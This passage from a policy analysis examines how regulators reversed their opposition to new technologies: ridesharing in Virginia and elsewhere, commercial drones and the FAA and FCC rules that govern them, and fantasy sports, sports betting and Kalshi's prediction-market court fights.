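Virginia officials were already leaning toward the companies before the emails, so the emails probably deserve less credit than Barry and Pollman give them. In February a DMV official had told Lyft that the agency did not want to block innovative answers to traffic congestion. About a week before the letters went out, Layne said he liked the companies' business models but that they were breaking the law until somebody changed it, according to Government Technology's *Virginia DMV Orders Lyft, Uber to Stop Operating*. The letters seem to have been an attempt to make the companies comply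 while the state prepared to legalise them. Barry and Pollman's account of Virginia relies on the same Washington Post article and adds no independent evidence.

The campaign brought permission for ridesharing in Virginia forward by at least six months and let Uber's lobbyist propose the first draft, but the state would probably have permitted ridesharing without the campaign. The wording of the old law also mattered. "Immediate and urgent need" was vague enough for the same agency to read it both ways within four months, and without that clause the companies would have had to wait for the legislature.

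### California, Austin and London

California had reversed course in a similar way before Virginia did. In November 2012 the state's Public Utilities Commission fined Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar, $20,000 each. By the end of January 2013 it had signed interim agreements that let Uber and Lyft operate while it wrote rules, and it adopted those rules on 19 September 2013.

| Place | Action against the service | Permission | Who granted it | Time between |
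|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Fines, November 2012 | Interim agreements, January 2013 | The commission that had issued the fines | About 11 weeks |
| Virginia | Cease-and-desist letters, 5 June 2014 | Temporary permits, 6 August 2014 | The department that had sent the letters | 62 days |
| Austin | Voters kept fingerprint checks, 7 May 2016 | State law, 29 May 2017 | Texas legislature and governor | Almost 13 months |
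| London | Refusal to renew licence, 22 September 2017 | 15-month licence, 26 June 2018 | A magistrates' court | About 9 months |

California fits poorly with the idea that companies win by growing too big to ban. Lyft and Sidecar had launched there only months before the fines, and Uber did not let drivers without a chauffeur's licence use their own cars until February 2013, after its interim agreement, according to the Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles. None of them had many passengers. But Sidecar's founder had persuaded the legislature in 2010 to change the insurance code for people who shared their cars, so some of the lobbying came before the service. The most likely explanation is that the commission thought the service was worth having and did not want to close it while working out the insurance.

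Austin is the best evidence that companies with heavy spending and many users can still lose a fight over regulation. The city council voted in December 2015 to require fingerprint-based background checks on drivers. Uber and Lyft forced a referendum on replacing the rules and spent more than $8 million on it, far more than their opponents. They lost by about 56 percent to 44 and left the city two days later. In November 2015, Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, had spent about the same amount, $8.4 million, in San Francisco, another rich, liberal, technology-minded city, and defeated a limit on short-term rentals by ten points.

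The companies then took the dispute to the state. On 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that moved the regulation of ridesharing from Texas cities to a state agency and did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin immediately. This was not a rapid reversal by the definition used here, because the companies had left rather than face enforcement, and the city lost its authority over ridesharing without ever changing its position.

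In London, Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis and private-hire cars, decided that Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold a licence. Its objections included how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. Thelen notes that a petition against the decision collected 500,000 signatures within hours, but the regulator did not give way. Uber could keep operating while it appealed, so its passengers never lost the service, and the case is a weaker test of their influence than it appears.

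By the time of the hearing, Uber had replaced managers, changed its practices and accepted that the refusal had been right. The court considered whether Uber had become fit since the refusal and granted a probationary licence. It did not find that the regulator had gone beyond its powers. In November 2019, Transport for London again refused to renew the licence, after it found that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts, and in September 2020 a court again granted one. This resembles ordinary licensing, in which a company loses permission, fixes the problem and reapplies, more than it resembles what happened in Virginia.

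### One app in three countries

The dispute in most American cities was over UberX, which connects passengers with unlicensed drivers in their own cars. Uber offered the same service in Europe as UberPop, but when Thelen wrote, the United States was the only rich democracy where it had survived. To find out why, she compared the United States with Germany and Sweden, using interviews, documents and 631 newspaper articles.

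Earlier taxi regulation, public transport and party politics don't adequately explain why rules for Uber differed from place to place. Germany and the United States both had tightly regulated taxi markets but reached opposite results. Sweden had deregulated its taxis in 1990 but ended up with tighter rules for Uber than the United States. Good public transport could explain the result in Germany but not in Sweden or New York. Party politics explains little, since the main parties within each country mostly agreed.

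Thelen argues that Uber provoked a different dispute in each country, and that what was in dispute determined who took part. In the United States, disputes went to city councils and state assemblies. Uber could play jurisdictions off against each other and present its fight as one between consumers and a taxi monopoly. Few people like taxi monopolies, so politicians in both parties wanted to be on the consumers' side.

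German taxi companies had national associations and went to court at once. Uber was offering UberPop in Berlin by April 2014, and when it expanded to Hamburg in July it met an injunction within days. In September a court granted a nationwide injunction, and in March 2015 a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban. Uber never recruited enough drivers to make the service good. Even in Munich passengers waited a long time for a car, so Uber had no large group of happy customers to mobilise, and their support would have been little help in court anyway. Virginia's taxi companies sued too, but the DMV issued its permits while their case was pending.

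In Sweden, the dispute over Uber was mainly about tax. Uber's payments to drivers came from the Netherlands, so the Swedish authorities had no record of the drivers' earnings. Taxi firms, unions and tax officials all agreed that everybody should pay for the welfare state, and they appealed to the public as taxpayers. Uber withdrew UberPop in May 2016 but kept a service with licensed drivers, and the government prepared rules to bring Uber's payments into the tax system.

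The newspaper counts fit this account. The taxi industry appeared in 58 percent of the German articles but only 23 percent of the American ones, and tax authorities were among the five most frequently mentioned actors only in Sweden. But a court case brought by taxi firms produces articles about taxi firms, so the counts partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to explain, and they cover only three countries. The order of events in Germany is stronger evidence, because the injunctions came before Uber had many customers there. Germany did not ban the company itself, and Uber later built a business there by sending requests to licensed hire-car firms.

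Lobbying therefore explains a good deal of the difference in ridesharing rules within the United States, but much less of the difference between countries. Uber had money, an app and a willingness to break rules everywhere. Each country's institutions determined whether Uber's opponents could get a binding decision before it had customers, and whether the decision-makers had to worry about those customers' votes.

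### Money, users and a service people wanted

It is also hard to separate the effects of money, mobilised users and a useful service, because they nearly always came together. In Illinois, a typical case, the legislature passed strict rules for ridesharing by a veto-proof majority in mid-2014. Uber emailed its account holders, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition asking Governor Pat Quinn to veto the bill. Uber also hired Quinn's former chief of staff as a lobbyist. Quinn vetoed the bill in August. Uber then mailed 60,000 fliers to voters in about 20 districts and gave a wavering legislator a tour of its Chicago offices. She later said that she "didn't have a solid grasp on what the bill said" when she voted for it. By the end of the year the sponsor had given up trying to override the veto, and the legislature had passed a milder bill that Uber accepted, the Daily Herald reported.

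Some Illinois legislators clearly changed their minds, but nobody can say whether the petition or the lobbyists persuaded them. The other cases help a little to answer that question.

Uber bought access by spending heavily on people who knew the officials already in office, whereas the crypto industry put its money mainly into elections. Uber had at least 161 lobbyists by the end of 2014, and 370 in 44 states by 2016, according to The Nation. Lobbying seems to work best on details that few voters follow, such as the text of Virginia's permit. Austin shows that it doesn't reliably win a public vote. It also can't be the full explanation, because the other side had money and connections too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Taxicab industry has history of lobbying, donations* blamed the taxi industry's influence for Virginia's letters. The institute favours free markets, so it was not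 neutral, but it was surely right that taxi owners had been lobbying for much longer than Uber.

Users made delay politically damaging. Their emails are weaker evidence of public opinion than they appear, because Uber chose when users wrote, whom they wrote to and what they argued. The emails also worked only on some officials, since de Blasio and Quinn gave way but London's regulator did not.

Ridesharing served many people better than taxis did. Metropolitics' *Ride Hailing Away from Democracy*, a review of a book about Uber in Washington, notes that taxi companies had long been criticized for underserving minority passengers. In Virginia, blind, deaf and autistic passengers were generally enthusiastic, though wheelchair users were less impressed. Alcohol-related crashes also fell, but the state could not tell whether ridesharing was the reason, according to the Virginia DMV's *Transportation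 Network Companies* (2016). Part of the benefit was temporary, because investors were paying for the low fares that produced loyal users.

The service probably mattered most, because the rest of the strategy would have failed without it. David Plouffe, who had run Barack Obama's 2008 campaign before he joined Uber, said of its supporters that "you can't manufacture it". He had an interest in saying so, but a company that nobody likes cannot get hundreds of people to write to the DMV on a Friday night. Lobbyists and mobilised users then helped the company get permission sooner and on better terms. This ranking is a judgement, since the three causes always appear together.

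### What the companies gave up

Every government that allowed ridesharing set conditions, which politicians cited as proof that they had not given in to the companies. Besides requiring insurance, background checks and audits, Virginia made the companies use only inspected vehicles and refuse passengers who hailed them on the street. These rules had practical benefits, such as a large insurance policy that covered passengers in a crash.

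The rules and penalties cost the companies very little. A Lyft spokeswoman said that the August conditions would not have a significant impact, since both companies already insured rides and checked drivers. Lata wrote that the permanent law's requirements were nearly identical to the company's existing screening. The penalties for the April offences totalled $35,000, while Uber was worth more than $40 billion by that December. The state did not fine the companies for defying its order for two months.

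The fees in Virginia's 2015 law may even have helped Uber and Lyft. The law charged each company $100,000 for its first certificate and $60,000 a year after that. Only Colorado charged as much. The Virginia DMV warned in 2016 that the fees might be keeping competitors out, much as taxi permits used to.

Enforcement was also lenient. Officers examined 1,685 ridesharing drivers up to September 2016 and found violations by 416, about a quarter, compared with more than half of the drivers they examined for other passenger carriers. Still, the DMV imposed no civil penalties in the 48 ridesharing cases it reviewed, while it imposed 19 in 168 cases involving other carriers.

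Some conditions on ridesharing did not last. Virginia required drivers to register their cars with the DMV for ridesharing, and 144,461 vehicles were registered by September 2016. The companies called the requirement an unnecessary burden. Police, airport officials and local tax officials wanted to keep it, and in December 2016 the DMV proposed no change. The legislature abolished the requirement in its next session, according to LegiScan's *VA SB1366* (2017).

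## Court rulings on legal authority and the opening of the skies to drones

No judge forced Virginia to admit Uber or the SEC to drop its cases against crypto exchanges. Still, there is an argument that courts should cause many reversals. When a new technology appears, an agency usually has only rules written for something else, and it stretches them to fit. Someone it has fined appeals, a judge finds that the rules don't cover the technology, and the agency has nothing left to enforce. If most reversals happen this way, a company can predict which restrictions courts will overturn by reading the statutes, without thinking much about elections or lobbying.

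A judge's ruling in March 2014 explains very little of how the United States came to allow commercial drone flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, had a general ban on these flights when the judge threw out a $10,000 fine against a man who had flown a drone for pay. By the end of August 2016, almost anyone who passed a knowledge test could fly a small drone for money.

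### The Pirker case

On 17 October 2011, Raphael Pirker flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a small remote-controlled aircraft with a camera, around the University of Virginia to take pictures of the campus and its medical centre for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500, under a crane, through a tunnel with moving vehicles in it, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. The agency fined him in June 2013, according to *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), a ruling by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties.

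The FAA had no regulations specifically for drones, so it charged Pirker under a general rule against operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless way that endangers people or property. Pirker argued that the rule did not apply to the Zephyr because it was a model aircraft.

Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge at the NTSB, agreed with him on 6 March 2014. In 1981 the FAA had asked model aircraft hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and away from populated areas, but compliance was voluntary. Geraghty inferred from this that the FAA did not regard models as aircraft. He added that if everything that flies were an aircraft, the FAA could prosecute someone for throwing a paper plane.

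In a 2007 policy notice, the FAA had tried to separate commercial drones from hobbyists' models by declaring that a model flown for business was an unmanned aircraft and needed special certification. According to Alan Armstrong Law's *NTSB Judge Order Questions FAA’s Authority to Punish Commercial Operators of UAV’s*, Geraghty held that the notice was not a valid rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. Without it, the law did not distinguish Pirker's drone from a hobbyist's model.

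The law firm Wiley's *Ruling on Drone Regulation is Only Minor Setback for FAA* assessed the decision more accurately than the trade publication AIN (2014), which reported that it cast doubt on the FAA's ability to regulate commercial drones. The FAA appealed the next day, and the appeal automatically suspended the decision, according to an FAA statement in PrecisionAg's *Judge Smacks Down FAA Authority Over UAS Operations (UPDATED)*. Other drone operators therefore could have relied on Pirker's victory for about one day.

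The ruling might have mattered a lot if it had stayed in effect. The FAA would have needed a new rule, and its eventual rule for small drones took 16 months from proposal to publication. It could have tried an emergency rule, but a court might have rejected one. In the meantime, thousands of operators could have started businesses and, like Uber's customers, made a new ban politically difficult.

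### The meaning of "aircraft"

On 17 November 2014, the safety board unanimously reversed Geraghty's decision. Under federal law, any device designed or used for flight is an aircraft, with no exception for models or for aircraft without a pilot on board. Pirker argued that people "use" an aircraft only when they ride in it. The board replied that people buy drones to use them for something, such as photography or fun. It also pointed out that the FAA already regulated kites and unmanned balloons as aircraft.

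The main question was whether the FAA needed its 2007 notice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FAA argued that the recklessness rule applied to every aircraft even if the notice was not binding. The board accepted this argument, so the notice's procedural flaw no longer mattered. The recklessness rule had gone through notice and comment in the 1980s.

The board's answer to the paper plane objection was weaker. It acknowledged that the definition was extremely broad and said the FAA could choose not to charge some operators. Hobbyists would then depend on officials' restraint, which is a bit uncomfortable, but many broad laws work this way.

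The board did not decide whether Pirker had been reckless, and sent that question back for a hearing. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it also did not address the FAA's distinction between commercial and non-commercial flights. News organisations had raised free-speech objections, but the board has no power to settle constitutional questions. In January 2015, Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting a violation. No federal court ruled on the case.

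The case left the FAA with more authority than it had seemed to have in March. If a drone is an aircraft, federal statutes require its owner to register it and obtain an airworthiness certificate, and its operator to be a certified pilot. The FAA had designed its certificates for planes with people in them, so these requirements effectively banned most commercial drones.

### How Congress opened the skies

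Regulators still allowed civilian drones, because Congress had already ordered it. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012 told the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to write a rule allowing civilian use of small drones. Cooley, a law firm that helped film companies win the first exemptions, attributes the mandate to industry pressure and a fear of falling behind other countries. Congress set a deadline of September 2015 for bringing small drones into the national airspace. Section 333 of the Act let the secretary of transportation allow low-risk drones to fly sooner, without an airworthiness certificate. Section 336 protected hobbyists by barring new FAA rules on model aircraft that met certain conditions.

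Seven film and television companies applied for exemptions from the FAA's flying rules in late May 2014. While they waited, only the oil company BP had an exemption, which let it fly a drone at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, according to Fortune (2014). On 25 September the FAA approved six of the seven applications and was considering 40 requests from other companies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS* (2014). The FAA granted its 1,000th exemption about a year after the first ones, JD Supra reported.

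The general rule for small drones, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, about eleven months after Congress's deadline. By then the department had issued thousands of exemptions, according to the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The rule removed much of the cost of the early permissions:

| | First film exemptions, September 2014 | Part 107, August 2016 |
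|---|---|---|
| Approval | Separate application by each company | None for flights within the limits; waivers for others |
| Operator | Private pilot certificate, normally at least 40 hours' flying | Knowledge test and security check, about $150 |
| Place | Closed film sets | Generally up to 400 feet, not over bystanders; air traffic control's permission near many airports |
| Time | Daytime | Daytime and twilight |
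| Distance | Within the operator's sight | Within sight of the operator or an observer |

Geraghty's ruling may still have hurried the FAA along. The film companies applied for exemptions less than three months after the ruling, and the FAA granted them 53 days before the safety board's decision, when the agency could not be sure of winning. An agency in that position has a good reason to offer operators a legal route, since operators with permits are less likely to challenge its authority.

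The evidence that fear of losing in court drove the exemptions is weaker than the evidence against it. The Transportation Department and the FAA had published plans in 2013, before the ruling, for bringing drones into the airspace. The FAA could also have slowed down after it won in November, but it issued exemptions by the thousand. The film industry's influence probably mattered more than the ruling. Its trade association organised the applications, and the association's chairman, former senator Chris Dodd, joined the transportation secretary on the call that announced the approvals.

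Drones are a poor example of a rapid reversal. The film exemptions came 203 days after Geraghty's ruling, but the ruling did not set off the change. It was mostly slow liberalisation by statute, and the exemptions came more than 31 months after the 2012 Act.

### A victory that lasted seven months

In December 2015 the FAA required hobbyists to register drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Registration cost $5, and about 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time a court struck down the rule, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself, argued that the rule violated Section 336.

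The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Taylor in *Taylor v. Huerta* on 19 May 2017. The FAA had argued that federal law always required owners to register aircraft and that the agency was merely ending its leniency toward hobbyists. The court found that the rule imposed new duties, fees and penalties, and was therefore the kind of rule Congress had prohibited. The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety, but the court held that the statute had to be followed as written. Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion and later joined the Supreme Court, added that Congress was "always free to repeal or amend" the ban, as Lawfare reported.

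Congress restored the registration rule in a defence bill, which the president signed on 12 December, 207 days after the decision. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the registration provision did not have to get through the Senate on its own. The crypto industry's CLARITY Act, a standalone bill, has so far failed to pass the Senate.

Even during those months, Taylor's victory was only partial. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the FAA kept registering recreational drones that did not meet all of Section 336's conditions, such as following a national organisation's safety guidelines. Taylor asked the court to hold the agency in contempt, but the court refused. He also challenged Part 107 and lost in July 2018, because Section 333 plainly authorised the FAA to regulate drones outside the hobbyists' exemption. Congress repealed Section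 336 in October 2018.

*Taylor v. Huerta* supports part of the argument from court rulings, since the court found that the FAA lacked authority and struck down its registration rule. But registration returned within seven months, because Congress wanted it and had a suitable bill to add it to. By the end of 2017, the FAA had the power it had sought in both the Taylor and Pirker cases, even though it had won only the second.

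### Opening and closing at the same time

The FAA is still loosening its rules. In 2021 it allowed some flights over people and at night, but under Part 107 most commercial drones cannot fly beyond the operator's sight without an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that this makes it hard to inspect a long pipeline or search a disaster area. On 7 August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, which would routinely allow flights beyond the operator's sight, including for package delivery and farming, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

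The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a June 2025 executive order had set for the final Part 108 rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft must give way when they meet at low altitude. Drones always yield under Part 107, but the proposal would change that in some cases. The FAA reopened public comments twice and sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, with another deadline due that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

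Meanwhile, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has restricted the drones themselves. Drones communicate by radio, so companies need the FCC's authorisation to sell new models. On 21 December 2025, a group of national security agencies and other officials convened by the White House determined that foreign-made drones and their critical parts posed an unacceptable security risk. The group cited surveillance, data theft and the danger of someone abroad disabling drones through software updates. The FCC added them to its list of banned equipment the next day and concluded that the law required it to do so, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025).

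The listing blocks new authorisations. It does not immediately affect models that already have one, but even a minor change to a product often requires a new authorisation, and the FCC has a process for stopping sales of older models too (Holland & Knight, 2025). In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones that met "Buy American" standards or held certain defence certifications, according to Caixin Global (2026).

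An American farmer may soon be able to fly a drone beyond the horizon but may not be able to buy the newest model from DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker. The same president wants both things, so this is not really a conflict between two agencies. The executive order that set the FAA's deadline also called for a strong domestic drone industry, and the security determination cited that order.

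The restriction took one day because the FCC was updating a list on instructions from the security agencies. The permission was still unfinished sixteen months after the proposal because the FAA had to go through notice and comment. The procedure an agency must follow matters more to its speed than whether it is restricting or permitting a technology.

A court win against one agency also leaves another agency's restrictions in place. The Pentagon lists DJI as a company that supports China's military, which stops the Defense Department from contracting with it. On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ordered a lower court to reconsider the listing because its judge had relied only on unclassified evidence (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). The decision did not change the FCC's restrictions (McNabb, 2026).

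### Procedure, statute and constitution

DJI (2026) asked another federal appeals court in February to overturn the FCC's listing. It argues that the FCC skipped required procedures, exceeded its statutory authority and violated the Fifth Amendment. A win would help DJI more on some of these grounds than on others.

A procedural win is usually the least valuable kind for a challenger because the same agency can try again. If the court finds that the FCC skipped a step, the FCC can take that step and list the drones again. Pirker had the same problem, since the FAA could have proposed the same policy as a rule and taken comments even if Geraghty's view of the 2007 notice had survived. But a procedural loss can end a policy if the agency has no better justification, which is roughly what happened to the SEC over bitcoin funds. A procedural win also gives a company time, and one that can attract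 customers quickly may need only a year or two.

A ruling that the agency lacks authority under the statute is stronger, since the agency cannot fix the problem itself, but its value depends on whether Congress overrides it. Taylor's win lasted seven months because Congress disagreed with the result. If Congress had been indifferent or deadlocked, the win could have lasted for decades. DJI would be in a weak position, since Congress itself ordered a security review of its products, with a December 2025 deadline. A court win on the statute would probably send the question back to a legislature already suspicious of the company.

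Constitutional rulings, such as the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on sports betting, are the hardest to undo, because neither the agency nor Congress can simply restore the same restriction. If a court had accepted the news organisations' free-speech argument in Pirker's case, the government could not have kept a blanket ban on filming news from drones, although it could still have limited where and how they flew. But some constitutional rulings only require the government to follow a fairer procedure. If the court finds that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving DJI no fair chance to respond, officials can hear the company's response and then ban its drones again.

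## Online betting, allowed by one authority and prosecuted by another

DJI has to satisfy several agencies, but they all belong to one government, and a president could probably make them agree. Nobody can do that for online betting in the United States, because the federal government and the states each have power over gambling. One government can therefore prosecute a company that another has allowed to operate. Authority is divided in this way whenever two or more public bodies have legal power over the same activity and none can give the others orders.

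Divided authority makes reversals partial, because one regulator can reverse its position while the others do not. It also makes them slow to settle, because the company and the regulators that still object may fight for years over whose decision counts.

### Fantasy sports in New York

In daily fantasy sports, customers pay an entry fee, pick a team of real athletes and win money if their team's statistics beat those of other entrants' teams. By 2015, two companies, DraftKings and FanDuel, dominated the business. Both pointed to the federal Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, which banned accepting payments for illegal online bets and exempted fantasy contests that met certain conditions. But the exemption applied only to that Act, which left state gambling laws unchanged.

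On 10 November 2015 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, ordered DraftKings and FanDuel to stop taking entries from people in the state because he considered their daily fantasy sports contests illegal gambling. A month later a judge agreed with him and ordered the companies to stop, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order the same day. In March 2016 the companies agreed to stop running paid contests in New York while they waited for the legislature to act. The legislature voted to legalise the contests in June, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the law on 3 August, 267 days after Schneiderman's order. The law taxed the companies' New York revenue at about 15 percent.

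The reversal was rapid, but Schneiderman never changed his view of the old law. The legislature replaced it, and his office then had to defend the new one. New York's constitution bans most gambling, and opponents argued that legislators could not get around the ban by declaring fantasy sports a game of skill. Two lower courts agreed at least in part, but the state's highest court upheld the law by four votes to three in March 2022.

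The permission also applied only within the state. Nevada had told the companies in October 2015 that they needed gambling licences, and they left. Virginia legalised the contests in March 2016, under the same governor who had allowed Uber to operate there.

### New Jersey wins the right to allow betting

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, a 1992 federal law, barred states from authorising ordinary sports betting, with exceptions for a few that already had it, chiefly Nevada. New Jersey wanted the business for its casinos and racetracks, so it passed laws in 2012 and 2014 to allow betting. The sports leagues sued both times and won in the lower courts.

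On 14 May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the 1992 law in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress may regulate people and companies directly but may not tell state legislatures which laws to pass. Legal sports betting began in New Jersey 31 days later, and nearly forty states now allow it in some form.

*Murphy* let each state decide whether to allow sports betting, and Utah, Texas and California still do not. A company that wanted to operate nationwide therefore needed a licence from every state and had to pay every state's taxes. Alito also noted that Congress could regulate sports betting itself. The companies that run prediction markets argue that it already has, in a 2010 financial reform law drafted mostly with the banking crisis in mind.

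### A bet that might be a swap

An event contract usually pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract that pays if a team wins costs 60 cents, traders are putting the team's chances at roughly 60 percent. Customers of a prediction market trade with each other and the exchange charges a fee, whereas a sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined event contracts more broadly as derivatives whose payoff depends on a specified event, occurrence or value. A derivative is a contract whose price depends on something else.

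Kalshi, a New York company, is the largest prediction market in the United States. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, licensed it in 2020 as a "designated contract market". The licence matters because the Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures and swaps on such exchanges. In an ordinary swap, two parties exchange payments. An airline, for example, might pay a bank a fixed price for fuel each month and receive the market price in return, so that it can plan its costs.

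The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defined swaps much more broadly, to include payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A football game is arguably such an event, since broadcasters, hotels and sponsors have money at stake. On a literal reading, a bet between two friends in an office might also count as a swap.

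Congress also let the CFTC block event contracts that are contrary to the public interest and involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. In 2011 the agency turned this power into a ban, Rule 40.11. It said at the time that banning gaming contracts matched Congress's intent to "prevent gambling through the futures markets", according to the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

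An exchange can start offering a new contract without waiting for approval if it certifies in writing that the contract complies with the law. If the CFTC does nothing, the contract stays on sale.

### The CFTC changes sides

In June 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC blocked them that September on the grounds that they involved gaming and illegal activity, and Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Jia Cobb, threw out the order because the contracts involved neither, according to a timeline by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). She did not rule on whether they were contrary to the public interest. An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling on 2 October, and Kalshi's customers traded on the presidential election over the next month.

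The Biden-era CFTC continued its appeal over election contracts, having already proposed in *Event Contracts* (2024) to spell out which contracts involve gaming. In the last week of Biden's presidency, it also opened a review of sports contracts from Crypto.com, a Kalshi rival. Kalshi started offering its own sports contracts within days of Trump's inauguration. The CFTC's new leadership issued no order against either company and dropped the election appeal in May 2025.

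On 4 February 2026 the CFTC withdrew the 2024 proposal and a staff advisory on sports contracts, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Thirteen days later it told the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the West, that states trying to regulate prediction markets were undermining the agency's exclusive jurisdiction. Nevada sued Kalshi the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* (2026). The CFTC has since sued several states.

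Only the election contracts come close to meeting the definition of a rapid reversal. The CFTC had blocked them, and it dropped its appeal about 15 weeks after the inauguration, but by then the court ruling had let Kalshi sell them for seven months. The agency allowed Kalshi's sports contracts by never acting against them, so it had nothing to reverse.

### Four appeals courts, two answers

State regulators sent Kalshi cease-and-desist letters, and it sued them. By September 2026 it had sued 15 states and was in litigation in 20, according to *Kalshi's general counsel looks to Supreme Court after New Jersey appeal* (Kinery, 2026). In each case Kalshi argues that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law on the same matter. Disputes over state AI laws raise the same issue. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Where it has not, judges ask whether federal regulation of the subject is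 so thorough that it leaves the states no room (field preemption), or whether a state law would obstruct the federal one (conflict preemption).

The Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for Kalshi against New Jersey on 6 April 2026. Judge David Porter held that sports contracts on a licensed exchange are swaps, and found both field and conflict preemption (ElHachem, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court*). A lot depended on how he framed the question. New Jersey asked whether Congress had taken over sports gambling, but Porter thought the better question was whether it had taken over trading on federally licensed exchanges (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*). Judge Jane Roth dissented because she thought Kalshi was selling sports gambling.

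Kalshi lost to Nevada in the Ninth Circuit on 28 August, when a unanimous panel held that sports contracts are wagers, not swaps. *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) describes a letter in which Kalshi's lawyer says the panel also relied heavily on the CFTC's Rule 40.11, which it read as a flat ban on gaming contracts. If that reading is right, Kalshi was seeking federal protection for a product that federal law prohibited. The panel sent the question of election contracts back to the trial court. In September the same court sided with two Native American tribes that objected to Kalshi taking bets on their land.

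On 25 September the Sixth Circuit decided cases from Ohio and Tennessee together, because the trial courts had reached opposite results. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and that even if they were, the Commodity Exchange Act would not displace the states' gambling laws, either expressly or by implication. This is the worst of the four rulings for Kalshi, since the company would have to overturn both holdings to win.

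The Fourth Circuit ruled for Maryland on 17 November, again by two votes to one (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, Reuters). The two judges in the majority wrote separately and relied on different grounds. Judge DeAndrea Benjamin dissented because she thought the contracts were swaps.

All four rulings were about preliminary injunctions, so the judges were estimating who would probably win. No court has yet held a full trial. The standard for granting an injunction also varied, and in the Third Circuit, Porter (2026) required only "a reasonable chance of success".

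The judges who ruled for the states seem to have the stronger argument about what Congress meant. In 2010 the 1992 law still barred most states from allowing sports betting, so it would have been strange for Congress to legalise it in every state that year through a definition in a banking law, without saying so. Federal law also generally requires members of the public to trade swaps on a licensed exchange, so if every bet on a game is a swap, the sportsbooks that states license have been breaking federal law all along.

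Kalshi's best reply is that the definition is broad, and that Congress often writes broadly because it cannot foresee every product. National exchanges would also be hard to run if each state could decide what they sell. "It cannot be regulated by 50 different regulators," a Kalshi spokeswoman said in NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026).

### Utah brings felony charges

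Utah prohibits all gambling. Kalshi sued the state in February 2026 to stop it from enforcing the ban, but a federal judge refused to block enforcement. The Tenth Circuit also declined to block it while the appeal is pending. In late October, the CFTC sued Utah. The next day, the state charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, according to the law professor Vladeck (2026) in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*.

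Utah Attorney General Derek Brown filed 14 charges, 13 of them felonies, on 28 October, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). The defendants included Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, and its chief operating officer, Luana Lopes Lara, who were due in court on 4 December. Kalshi announced on 23 November that it had halted trading in Utah because the judge in the CFTC's case was not going to stop the state immediately. Brown asked the court to drop the charges the next day. He said that if Kalshi came back, "so will the charges", the Associated Press reported in *Utah asks to drop charges against Kalshi and its founders* (Levy, 2026).

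Utah dropped the case after getting what it wanted, though a regulator that drops a case has usually backed down. The state's gambling policy did not change, and a separate lawsuit to make Kalshi hand over its Utah profits is continuing.

Barry and Pollman warned that defiance works badly against criminal penalties, and this was true for Kalshi, as it had been for the owners of online poker sites. Kalshi said that more than 177,000 people in Utah used its service. Those users didn't help the company, because the decisions were made by a prosecutor enforcing a popular ban and by judges who aren't accountable to customers.

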